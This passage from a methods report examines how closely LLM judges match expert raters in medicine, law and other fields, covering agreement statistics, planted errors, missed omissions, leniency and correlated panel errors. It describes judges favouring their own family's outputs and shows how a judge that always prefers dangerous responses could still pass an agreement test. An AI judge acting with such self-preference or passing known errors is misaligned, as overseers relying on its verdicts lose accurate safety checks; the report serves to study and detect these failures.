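Omar and colleagues simulated a model that gave random labels. It never passed when human agreement was between 0.1 and 0.2, but it passed in 6% to 12% of runs when agreement was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when it was below 0.05. These simulations used 200 items, and using more would not help. According to the same formulas as before, random labels that occur in the same proportions as the human ones would pass, given enough items, whenever human agreement is below about 0.13. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

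Expert panels can fall below that level on a similar measure, as the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study did when they rated the severity of potential harm. Passing the test on such labels would show only that a model disagrees with the psychiatrists about as much as they disagree with each other. The team would have to clarify the question or settle on a standard, then collect new labels. Both papers tell users to report human agreement alongside the test result, which also makes it harder to pass by recruiting careless raters.

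### What a pass leaves open

Neither test can show that the experts are right, because a model can pass by sharing their mistakes or fail by being more accurate than they are.

The experts may also belong to different schools of thought. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a model that followed the larger of two groups usually passed even if it ignored the smaller one. They found a similar problem in real safety labels for chatbot conversations. Four models passed when compared with all 123 raters, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx raters. A hospital could run the test separately for surgeons and general practitioners if each item has at least three labels from each group.

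Both tests compare the model with one expert, so a pass doesn't justify replacing a whole panel. When good experts err independently, their majority vote is more accurate than a model that is only as good as one of them. Asking the model three times won't make it as accurate as the panel if it makes the same mistakes each time.

A pass also applies only to the model, prompt and kind of question the team tested. A model that passed on questions about adults may fail on questions about children's doses, and an update from its developer can change its labels without warning. The team should withhold some expert-labelled items from the developer and repeat the test whenever the model or prompt changes. If the kind of question changes, the team will need new expert labels.

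### A separate test for dangerous items

A judge can pass the AltRA-Test while getting every dangerous pair wrong. Suppose 2% of pairs contain a dangerous response. Two experts disagree on 20% of the ordinary pairs, mostly about style, but each picks the safe response in 98% of the dangerous pairs. They then disagree on 19.7% of all pairs. A judge that matches the experts on ordinary pairs as well as they match each other, but always prefers the dangerous response, disagrees with an expert on 21.6% of all pairs. That is about 10% more disagreement than between two experts, and the test allows 15%, so with enough pairs this judge is almost certain to pass.

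The team therefore needs a separate set of dangerous items, because a larger random sample doesn't solve the problem. It should use this set to measure the judge's sensitivity directly and compare the judge's miss rate with the limit it set from the consequences of a miss. It should also measure each expert's miss rate on the same items, using confirmed answers where they exist and the other experts' labels where they don't.

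Kappa and alpha are misleading when the test set contains only responses that experts labelled unsafe. Suppose there are 300 such responses and the judge labels 297 of them unsafe. Its sensitivity is 99%, but its kappa is 0, because a judge that labelled 99% of responses unsafe at random would be expected to agree with the experts just as often. The number of misses is more useful. With three misses in 300, the judge's true miss rate could still be as high as about 2.6%, which would meet a limit of 4% but not 1%.

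The team also has to check specificity on safe responses, since a judge that calls everything unsafe has perfect sensitivity. The best test cases are safe responses that look risky, such as an answer that correctly tells someone who takes no other medicine the usual dose of ibuprofen.

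## How closely model judges have matched experts in medicine, law and other fields

Studies comparing model judges with experts in several fields can help a team guess how its own test will turn out. The most useful ones also report how often the experts agreed with each other. With some exceptions, model judges have come closest to experts when checking whether an answer contains a stated fact, and have done worse when deciding whether it was safe or suited the patient. The studies measure agreement so differently that 66% in one can be a better result than 96% in another.

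### Choosing the better medical answer

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of answers to 25 questions from their own field. GPT-3.5 Turbo had written one answer in each pair and GPT-4o the other. The judge, GPT-4, agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. When the researchers prompted it to act as an expert in the field, agreement rose to 68% and 64%. Dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time, and psychologists 72%.

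With only 25 questions per field, one changed verdict could account for a four-point rise, so this is weak evidence that an expert persona helps. The written reasons are more informative. The experts objected to harmful or outdated advice that GPT-4 passed over. One psychologist called a response harmful because it gave someone a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. The experts also tended to find short, plain answers clearer, while GPT-4 often treated extra detail as a sign of clarity.

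Judges newer than GPT-4 can still struggle with this kind of task. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) gave frontier models the same blinded comparisons as medical specialists. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest. The study measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers, averaged −0.20, and a panel of several models averaged −0.07.

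When systems are close in quality, small disagreements can sharply lower rank correlation, because a few changed verdicts can make two systems swap places. Still, these judges would have been little help to a hospital choosing between the second- and third-best systems.

### Checking medical answers against criteria

HealthBench's criteria are narrower than preferences. Most are written for a single question, and might require an answer to name the right medicine and dose. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) write in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* that HealthBench's developers at OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 matched human experts on all 34 criteria they evaluated.

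*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer graders on a version of HealthBench adapted for Japan. Two physicians independently judged whether answers met the criteria, and a group that included other physicians settled their disagreements. The best of nine graders, a fairly small open model called Qwen3.8-27B, had a kappa of 0.70 against the 997 final labels. The two physicians had initially agreed with each other on 75.6% of the items they both judged, a kappa of 0.51.

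This doesn't mean that the grader is better than a physician, because settled labels contain fewer mistakes than one physician's labels. If the physicians disagreed only because of independent mistakes, each would be right about 86% of the time. With labels split as evenly as these, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.72 against the correct answers, so the best grader is roughly as accurate as one physician.

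A model's skill at answering questions did not predict its skill at grading. GPT-6.1-Sol scored higher than Qwen3.8-27B on the benchmark but ranked last of the nine graders. When Hisada and colleagues added up the points for each case, GPT-6.1-Sol's scores were off by 0.261 on average, slightly more than the 0.235 difference between the two physicians.

A grader can also correctly apply a criterion that is itself wrong. In a case of chest pain, the machine-translated criterion required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 answers met it. After the team adapted the criterion for Japan, 48 of the 54 did. Some faults came from the original HealthBench, including a criterion that deducted eight points for desirable first-aid instructions. Two raters who applied that criterion correctly would agree with each other, but both would penalise good advice.

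Williams and colleagues got much worse results with broader criteria. Six clinicians and five model judges rated answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda from 1 to 5 on qualities such as understanding of the local context. A judge counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

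| Judge | Criteria on which it was equivalent, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 |
| MedGemma | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 |
| gpt-oss | 0 |
| Best weighted combination | 5 |
| Equally weighted combination | 1 |

GPT-5 was harsher than the clinicians on eight criteria, and Gemini was more lenient on eight. The judges gave almost every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, although the local clinicians saw bias in some of them. When the answers were in Kinyarwanda instead of English, three of the five judges gave scores that were clearly further from the clinicians' scores, while one gave scores that were closer.

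The clinicians did not agree closely with each other either. Their average kappa was 0.32, compared with 0.22 between a clinician and a model. The models' average kappa with each other was 0.53, so a team that took this agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

The models were from 2025, and the prompts were simple. Williams and colleagues think Rwandan guidelines and worked examples might narrow the gap. They also point out that HealthBench uses specific yes-or-no criteria, while their study rated general qualities on a five-point scale, which may help explain why the results differ so much.

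### Judging safety and clinical reasoning

In *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, eight clinicians scored 75 conversations in which an AI assistant helped a simulated patient with tasks such as booking appointments or renewing prescriptions. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored the same conversations. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average of the two models' scores was within one point of the clinicians' average in 93% of conversations for conversational quality, 84% for triage (deciding how urgently the patient needed care) and 79% for clinical safety. Across the six qualities scored, clinicians were within one point of each other 63% to 93% of the time.

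Agreement within one point is a generous standard. Two raters who picked scores at random would meet it 52% of the time. Averaging also removes some of the noise that affects a comparison between two individual clinicians. The clinicians first completed three practice rounds, and after each one the team analysed where the clinicians and the jury disagreed. This may have taught the clinicians to score more like the jury.

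The jury's safety scores averaged 0.95 points lower than the clinicians'. Vatanparvar and colleagues consider this bias desirable because a strict jury is more likely to flag a problem than to miss one. But a jury could produce the same bias by taking about a point off every conversation's score, which would lead to more warnings without making it better at telling dangerous conversations from safe ones.

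Model judges can be stricter or more lenient than experts. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of three 2025 models was consistently stricter than panels of experts, although the jury and the panels generally agreed well. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), however, all four model judges accepted more responses than the stricter of two clinicians did. The two clinicians had a kappa of only 0.47 with each other, so how lenient a judge appears depends partly on which clinician it is compared with.

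In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) measured a model judge's errors separately for each criterion used to assess a clinical opinion. Physicians scored AI-written second opinions on difficult published cases from 0 to 3. The team then tuned the instructions for the judge, gpt-oss-120b, one criterion at a time. On cases not used for tuning, the judge's average error was 0.50 points for the management plan, 0.63 for factual accuracy, 0.89 for the coherence of the reasoning and 1.07 for safety. Tuning had roughly halved the error for factual accuracy, from 1.22, but did not reduce the error for safety.

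The largest error, 1.67, was for the final conclusion, which combined clarity, the diagnosis, the supporting evidence and the handling of uncertainty in a single score. A judge and a physician could therefore differ on it for many reasons. All these estimates are rough, since the reported averages and spreads suggest that each is based on only six to nine physician ratings.

Models can agree closely with people on some safety judgements. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) studied AI replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. A majority vote of three models had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, and Gemini alone had 0.75. Agreement varied widely by criterion. It was 0.97 for "No Referral", which concerns whether the reply directs the user to help, and 0.34 for "Embellishes", which presumably concerns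 whether it builds on the user's delusion. A judge can check for a referral by reading the reply, but recognising an embellishment also requires assessing what the user believes and how the reply might affect them.

### Law, finance and other professional work

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations, including law and finance, compare pieces of work such as reports and spreadsheets. Each comparison took over an hour on average. An automatic grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The measure gives half credit when one rater calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so a grader that always answered "tie" would score at least 50%.

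The grader did worse on work from strong OpenAI models, perhaps because it favoured output like its own. The grader agreed most with experts, and experts agreed most with each other, on work from the weakest models, because that work was easy to tell from a professional's. Agreement can therefore fall as AI systems improve, even if the judge is as good as before. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

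*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports much higher agreement on similar work. For each of 50 tasks, three experts checked an AI-produced deliverable against a list of criteria. GPT-6 Luna, which could open the files and run code, checked it against the same list. The model agreed with the experts on 96.2% of judgements (kappa 0.91), and the experts agreed with each other on 99.8%.

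The criteria explain much of the difference from GDPval. Each gives the value or property to look for, so the judge doesn't have to redo the task or even see the documents it was based on. For a criterion such as "the lease must give a notice period of 90 days", a lawyer has already done the legal work. The experts in Singh and colleagues' study spent three to eight hours on each task, including solving it and writing the criteria. Reusing the criteria can save a great deal of time when many systems attempt the same task, but writing them saves much less when every client's question is new.

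Both results pool many occupations, so neither shows how well a model judge matches lawyers or financial analysts in particular. Nagl and colleagues studied German legal answers, but they had too few answers per grader to support a firm conclusion.

### How well explicit criteria explain the differences

Comparing GDPval with MKA, and HealthBench with the Rwandan study, suggests that judges match experts better when the criteria are explicit and easy to check. But the judges, the experts and the work also differed between studies. The MKA judge was a generation newer than GDPval's grader, which could partly explain why it matched experts better.

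The psychosis study is better evidence because the same models and people applied every criterion to the same replies. Clinical summaries also fit the pattern, since a judge can check a summary against the patient's notes. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, o3-mini, now an old model, scored summaries with a fixed rating instrument. Its intraclass correlation with human raters was 0.82, where 1 means perfect agreement.

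Several results don't fit this pattern. The two Japanese physicians disagreed on nearly a quarter of their judgements even though the criteria were specific. Specific criteria can still leave room for interpretation, such as whether "see a doctor if it gets worse" counts as advice to seek urgent care. In the Rwandan study, most judges were too lenient about irrelevant content but were better at scoring omissions of important information. If the pattern were simple, one would expect them to score irrelevant content better, because it appears on the page, unlike an omission.

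The model judge in Bokov and colleagues' study agreed more closely with physicians on the management plan than on factual accuracy, but the samples were very small. In Szymanski and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with psychologists on which answer was more accurate 80% of the time, but with dietitians only 56%, or 67% when given an expert persona. Nutritional facts should be at least as easy to check as claims about mental health, but these figures probably come from about ten questions in each field, so chance may explain the difference.

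Triage is a more serious exception because it requires clinical reasoning. Vatanparvar and colleagues' jury was within one point of the clinicians' average in 84% of conversations, while clinicians were within one point of each other in only 70%. Averaging explains some of this gap, but the jury may also have applied the written scoring rules more consistently than individual clinicians did.

Explicit criteria can raise agreement without producing better labels. In JudgmentBench, lawyers' plain preferences matched the intended order of quality much better than their rubric scores did. A rubric can leave out what makes one legal memo more useful than another, and a model judge and an expert who both follow it will agree while missing the same thing.

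### Why the figures do not form a ranking

MKA is far ahead of GDPval in agreement between the judge and the experts, but the studies rank very differently when the judge's disagreement with the experts is compared with the experts' disagreement with one another.

| Task | Judge and experts disagreed | Experts disagreed with each other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, within one point (Vatanparvar and colleagues) | 16% | 30% | 0.5 |
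| Professional work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 34.3% | 29.2% | 1.2 |
| Dietetics, expert persona (Szymanski and colleagues) | 32% | 25% | 1.3 |
| Mental health, expert persona (Szymanski and colleagues) | 36% | 28% | 1.3 |
| Explicit criteria (Singh and colleagues) | 3.8% | 0.2% | 19 |

The MKA judge disagreed with an expert 19 times as often as another expert did. The AltRA-Test allows only about 15% more disagreement than there is between people, so this judge would be much further from passing than GDPval's grader, which disagreed about 17% more often. A team might still reasonably prefer the MKA judge if its errors are harmless and a 3.8% error rate is good enough. The ratio compares the model's reliability with another expert's, but it doesn't measure how many labels will be wrong or what consequences the errors will have.

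The ratios also don't give a fair ranking, because the percentages behind them measure different things. Vatanparvar and colleagues ignored differences of one point, and Patwardhan and colleagues gave half credit for some ties. Other studies report kappa, rank correlation or average error, which can't be converted into a percentage of matching labels without further information.

Agreement also depends on the mix of items being judged. Singh and colleagues removed some redundant passing judgements from high-scoring tasks to keep a balance of passes and failures. In Ren's comparison of judges on HealthBench, by contrast, a judge could reach high agreement by always answering "met". Vatanparvar and colleagues chose many conversations with extreme scores, which may be easier to agree on than the mediocre conversations a clinic would see every day.

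The human benchmark can vary with the experts chosen as much as a judge's score varies with the model. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, agreement between the study's author and one clinician on 50 responses had a kappa of 0.88, while agreement between the two independent clinicians on the same responses had a kappa of 0.47.

Results from different years are also hard to compare because both the judges and the answers they judge have changed. In 2024, GPT-4 chose between answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, two models of clearly different ability. A judge in 2026 may have to choose between two good answers that differ in one contraindication, so even a much more capable judge could agree with experts no more often. Finding out which judge is better requires running both on the same items and comparing them with the same experts, as Hisada and colleagues did with their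 nine graders.

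## Finding the errors that an agreement rate hides

Two AI judges can agree with experts equally often and still need different fixes. One may lack the information that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, so a correct reference answer would help it. Another may have that information but not the patient's list of medicines, so it needs the patient's record. A team can't choose the right fix from an agreement rate, so it has to look for the cause of the errors, and each common cause has a check that reveals it.

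### Questions the judge can't answer itself

A judge that doesn't know the answer to a question can rely on little except how convincing each response sounds. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters. Six models answered 160 business and finance questions written by financial professionals and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older test. Three people marked each answer, and the professionals who wrote the finance questions marked the answers to them. Five of the models then acted as judges and tried to pick the correct response from pairs with one right and one wrong answer. The table gives GPT-4o's kappa with the human verdicts.

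| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| A correct answer written by a person | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Using GPT-4o's own answer as the reference made the judging worse when that answer was wrong, because a response that repeated the mistake could look right. Using a correct reference written by a person fixed most of this problem.

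The reference has to be correct. In another comparison, averaged over five judges, kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with deliberately wrong ones. But an expert doesn't have to write the reference. References that GPT-4o wrote and people verified gave a kappa of 0.61, not far below the 0.69 for human-written ones. Each finance question and its answer took about an hour to write, clean up and verify, so checking a model's draft instead could save a lot of expert time.

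These judges are old, and a 2026 model could answer many more of the questions, but newer models still have the same weakness when the questions are hard enough. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 4,530 answers about perovskite solar cells. They computed the correct answers from 45,441 device records. The judge's kappa was 0.98 when it was given the correct answers and 0.56 when it wasn't. Giving it up to eight passages from the scientific literature instead raised kappa only to 0.58, since a few passages can't confirm a median taken over hundreds of devices. Most questions from patients don't require such statistics, so the drop may be smaller in medicine.

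With the passages, the judge in that study marked 20.8% of the answers as correct, almost matching the true figure of 20.4%. But it had wrongly rejected about 310 correct answers and wrongly accepted about 320 incorrect ones, and these errors nearly cancelled out in the overall figure.

To check for missing knowledge, a team can have the judge answer each question in the reference set before it sees any responses. Experts mark those answers, and the team then compares how often the judge's preferences match the experts' on the questions it got right and on the rest. If they match much less often on the questions it got wrong, the judge needs reference answers.

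A judge may also ignore a reference that contradicts what it learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with different ones and asked judges to grade responses against the replacements. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with the replacements. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets, so this is much less of a problem with newer judges. A hospital that has just changed a dosing guideline should still test its judge on some responses that are right under the new guideline and wrong under the old one.

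### Evidence the judge never saw

Even a knowledgeable judge can't catch an error that leaves no trace in the material it receives. Ghafouri tested this with AI agents that look up results and submit orders in a simulated hospital record system. The study started from 193 logs of correctly completed tasks, some produced by agents and some scripted. Ghafouri made 416 copies of these logs, put one error into each, and paired each faulty copy with its correct version.

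The eight types of error included acting on the wrong patient, changing a dose by a factor of ten, skipping a required laboratory test, and reporting a value that contradicts the patient's record. Another 60 copies had only harmless edits, such as reordered fields. Six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, judged each log separately.

The main measure was paired discrimination:

paired discrimination = share of faulty logs flagged − share of their correct versions flagged

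A judge that flags 90 of 100 faulty logs and 60 of their correct versions scores 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. A judge that flags 80 faulty logs and 5 correct ones scores 0.75. The second judge catches fewer errors, but a log it flags is much more likely to be faulty. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts don't depend on the error scores 0, even if it flags everything.

Ghafouri varied what the judges could see. In the results below, the judges were told to examine each step. A critical miss means failing to flag an error that could cause permanent harm or death, or make life-sustaining treatment necessary.

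| What the judges saw | Discrimination when the error left the final answer unchanged | Discrimination when it changed the answer | Critical misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 21% | 54% |
| The agent's actions as well | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0% | 39% |
| The record system's responses as well | 0.81 | 0.68 | 3% | 7% |
| The agent's reasoning as well | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% | 6% |

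Judges that saw only the final answer flagged more than half of the correct logs and could not tell them from the faulty ones. An agent that skips a laboratory test can give the same final answer as one that runs it, so no judge could find that error from the answer alone. Showing the judges what the record system had returned cut false alarms from 39% to 7%, because they could compare the agent's claims with the patient's data.

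Judges that saw the actions without the record's responses missed none of the most serious errors, but they also flagged 39% of the correct logs. With the full log, the judges' only four misses among the most serious errors came from MedGemma 27B, a model with extra medical training, which passed four of nine tenfold overdoses. Gemma 3 27B, its general-purpose counterpart, missed none. The most serious group contained only 12 errors, and fixed rules set the severity without review by clinicians.

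Adding the agent's reasoning lowered discrimination on misreported values by 0.18. Ghafouri also read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the judge acknowledged a contradiction with the record but still passed the log. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports a similar effect in 14 judges that assessed answers to questions with images. When a plausible explanation accompanied each answer, the share of wrong answers the judges rejected fell by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two points because they also accepted more of the correct answers.

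A team can check for missing evidence by running the judge on the same items with and without the source material. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), all three judges detected errors better when they had the source. The judge should receive everything the experts used when labelling, such as the medication list showing that the patient takes warfarin.

### Planting known errors in your own responses

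A team that already plants errors to add dangerous cases to its reference set can also use them to measure paired discrimination, as long as it keeps each original for comparison:

1. Take 100 or more responses that experts have approved.
2. Copy each one and introduce a single error of a known type, such as a missing warning or a filing deadline moved by a month.
3. Have an expert confirm that each copy is now wrong and record how serious the error is.
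4. Make some further copies with harmless changes, such as a reworded greeting.
5. Have the judge assess every version separately, in random order.
6. Calculate paired discrimination for each type of error, and list the critical misses and false alarms.

If the judge compares responses, the team can test the original and the faulty copy against the same rival response. Suppose the original, which warns against taking ibuprofen with warfarin, beats the rival in 85% of comparisons, and a copy that recommends ibuprofen still wins 80%. The dangerous change lowered the win rate by only five percentage points, when it should have reversed most of the preferences. Comparing the original directly with the faulty copy is an easier test for the judge, because the error is the only difference between them.

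The expert's confirmation in step 3 matters most for deletions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried 126 times to remove a fact completely from clinical notes, and 55 of the attempts failed a check by several models, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally. Without this check, a judge would lose marks for not reporting a fact as missing when it was still in the note.

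Planted errors test only for mistakes that someone thought of. They can show that a judge doesn't notice when a bleeding warning is missing, but a good result doesn't rule out that the judge overlooks other kinds of error.

### What a response leaves out

Omissions are hard for a judge to detect because they leave no sentence to check against the source. Fox and colleagues tested this on notes that AI systems write from conversations between doctors and patients. They measured how often a judge scored a flawed note below its correct version, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission.

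All eight designs used the same GPT-family model without a reasoning step, so a more careful judge might do better. Two of the designs still showed the gap with a Gemini model. Human reviewers may not have this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

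*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini could detect omissions in answers written for patients, using two datasets. The probability that a judge would score a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one was between 0.49 and 0.66, where guessing would give 0.5. Using the judges as a filter would have saved clinicians almost no work, because they would still have had to review at least 90% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

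When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they often identified different omissions. They fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of these cases, partly agreed in 45.2%, and completely disagreed in 30.2%. In one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician identified a missing warning against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge identified missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. An agreement rate counts this case as a success, but a developer who revised the answer to address only the judge's criticism would leave out the clinician's warning.

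The judges usually didn't mention the clinician's concern when they wrongly passed an answer. When they wrongly rejected one, they mostly flagged details that the clinician considered optional. Adding worked examples to the prompt made the judges reject more answers but didn't make them better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones.

DeLucia and colleagues' reference labels also have weaknesses. For HealthBench, GPT-4.1 graded each answer against the physicians' criteria, and an answer counted as complete if it met at least 75% of them. GPT-5 Mini then compared the reasons given by judges and clinicians, using a few examples labelled by two of the researchers. The figure of 24.6% therefore depends partly on one model's assessment of how well other models agreed with clinicians. In the other dataset, clinicians had recorded the omissions themselves, and the judges did even worse,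 at 0.49 to 0.56.

Fox and colleagues found a partial remedy for missed omissions. The model lists the facts established in the conversation, then checks whether each one appears in the note. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the correct notes. A single-prompt version flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the correct ones. Both versions still missed most omissions, especially when the missing fact also appeared under another heading. The team sells evaluation tools, so an independent test would be useful.

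For the warfarin question, a pharmacist can specify in advance that the answer must say the combination raises the risk of bleeding, advise against ibuprofen and suggest an alternative. The judge then answers yes or no for each point. A team can also ask experts to read the judge's reasons for a sample of correct rejections and count how often the judge identified the right problem.

### Errors that lean in one direction

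An AI judge may be consistently more lenient than experts. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and gave the shortened conversations to four models. A good response would recognise that something was missing, ask for it or express suitable uncertainty. The same four models then judged all 200 responses. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is a physician, rated 50 of them.

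The stricter clinician accepted 52% of the 50 responses and the other accepted 70%. The judges accepted between 66% and 84%. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the stricter clinician on 18 responses, and it accepted 17 of those that the clinician had rejected. If disagreements were equally likely in either direction, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 5,000 samples. The true probability is higher, because several responses answered the same prompt and so aren't independent.

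Only GPT-5.5 was also clearly more lenient than the less strict clinician. Afrasyab's own ratings closely matched the stricter clinician's, so a majority vote of the three raters mostly reflects the stricter standard. The deletions also produced some odd test cases. Of the 33 different prompts in the sample, 24 broke off mid-word and 14 could still be answered.

Other judges tend to be strict, as Vatanparvar and colleagues' jury was on clinical safety and GPT-5 was in Ren's comparison of judges on HealthBench. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI judge of legal answers agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers, often because it required more detail than the raters did, and wrongly accepted only 0.9%. The raters were two of the study's authors, who compared each answer with an official one and were not necessarily legal experts.

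These results don't support a general correction such as making every judge stricter. A team has to count how often its own judge accepts bad responses and how often it rejects good ones. If nearly all the errors are of the first kind, a higher bar for acceptance may help, but the judge will also reject more good responses.

The team should also count how often the judge uses each label. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), three models and two clinicians labelled 95 simulated emergency consultations. The models' majority vote agreed almost perfectly with each clinician on whether the AI doctor had given in to the patient, with kappas of 0.96 and 0.94. But the clinicians put 5.3% and 10.5% of the conversations in a category for avoiding the issue, which the models' majority vote never used.

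### Leniency towards the judge's own family

In Afrasyab's study, GPT-5.5 accepted 86% of its own responses, while the other three judges accepted an average of 70% of them. This 16-point gap overstates the favouritism because GPT-5.5 was lenient in general, accepting other models' responses at a rate about 5 points higher than the other judges did. Subtracting that difference leaves about 11 points.

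For GPT-5.5 alone, that remainder could be due to chance, but an analysis of all four judges found a small tendency to favour their own provider's responses (p = 0.04). Each provider had only one model in the study, so the judges may have favoured responses from their own model or a familiar style of writing. The effect was large enough to change GPT-5.5's safety ranking among the four models. It came second when it was the only judge and third when the other three judges scored it.

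A written rubric doesn't necessarily stop judges from favoring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked medical answers. They placed their own answers higher than other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions with the rubric and 1.26 without it.

The usual bias towards models from a judge's own family has exceptions. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that three Gemma judges gave other Gemma models too much credit on HealthBench, while two Llama judges were harder on other Llama models. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna found 62% of the critical information in answers by GPT-6 Luna, a model from its own family, while a Qwen judge found 82%. GPT-5.6 Luna was stricter than the Qwen judge with every model, but the gap was widest for GPT-6 Luna.

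A team that compares systems from several companies should include judges from other providers and repeat the subtraction from the GPT-5.5 example. Simply removing each system's own judge isn't quite fair, because each system then faces a different set of judges, and some judges are stricter than others.

### Why a panel of models can share a mistake

Taking a majority vote of several models seems a natural remedy for the faults of any one judge. It works well if the models make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a standard formula to estimate how much independent evidence a panel provides:

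effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If n judges make errors with an average correlation of r, the panel is worth n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent judges. Nine judges therefore count as nine if their errors are independent (r = 0), and as one if they always err on the same items (r = 1). Kohli had nine models from seven families judge, for 1,000 items, whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was 0.39, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

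All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. As a panel, they were right 72.0% of the time, about as often as the best single judge (71.8%), and on a second dataset the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. People disagreed about many of these items, so some of the shared errors may reflect debatable labels.

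Newer and more accurate judges can make errors that are even more correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 preference pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Across the study's six frontier models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company, so mixing companies did not help much.

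The study does not establish why. Models may learn the same conventions from similar training data. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes 6 of 198 difficult science questions that four models from different families all got wrong. On one of them, all four made the same assumption about the motion and so answered 2,500 revolutions instead of the reference answer of 3,536. Different kinds of judge can also share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a cheaper type of model made 84 errors with high confidence, and a panel of three language models gave the same wrong answer in 73 of those cases.

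Mixing strong and weak models makes a panel's errors more varied, but not always less frequent. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small open-weight ones, which raised the effective number of judges to 3.8. On the 400 preference pairs, this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models. On a set of safety comparisons, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% to 68.0%.

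A panel of AI judges can still be useful when their errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes but together outperformed every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a model from another family helped more than adding another prompt.

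A team can find out whether a panel helps by running every judge on the expert reference set, comparing the majority vote with the best single judge, and counting the items that all the judges got wrong. Experts should also review some of the unanimous verdicts. In Afrasyab's study, all four judges accepted 31 of the 50 responses, and the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those.

### When a rule adds more than another model

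Combining all six of Ghafouri's judges raised paired discrimination to about 0.85, from 0.81 for the best single judge. Adding a rule-based checker helped much more. The checker is an ordinary program that compares the agent's actions with the patient's record and a list of requirements, such as a laboratory test before certain orders. The table gives the share of errors each method detected.

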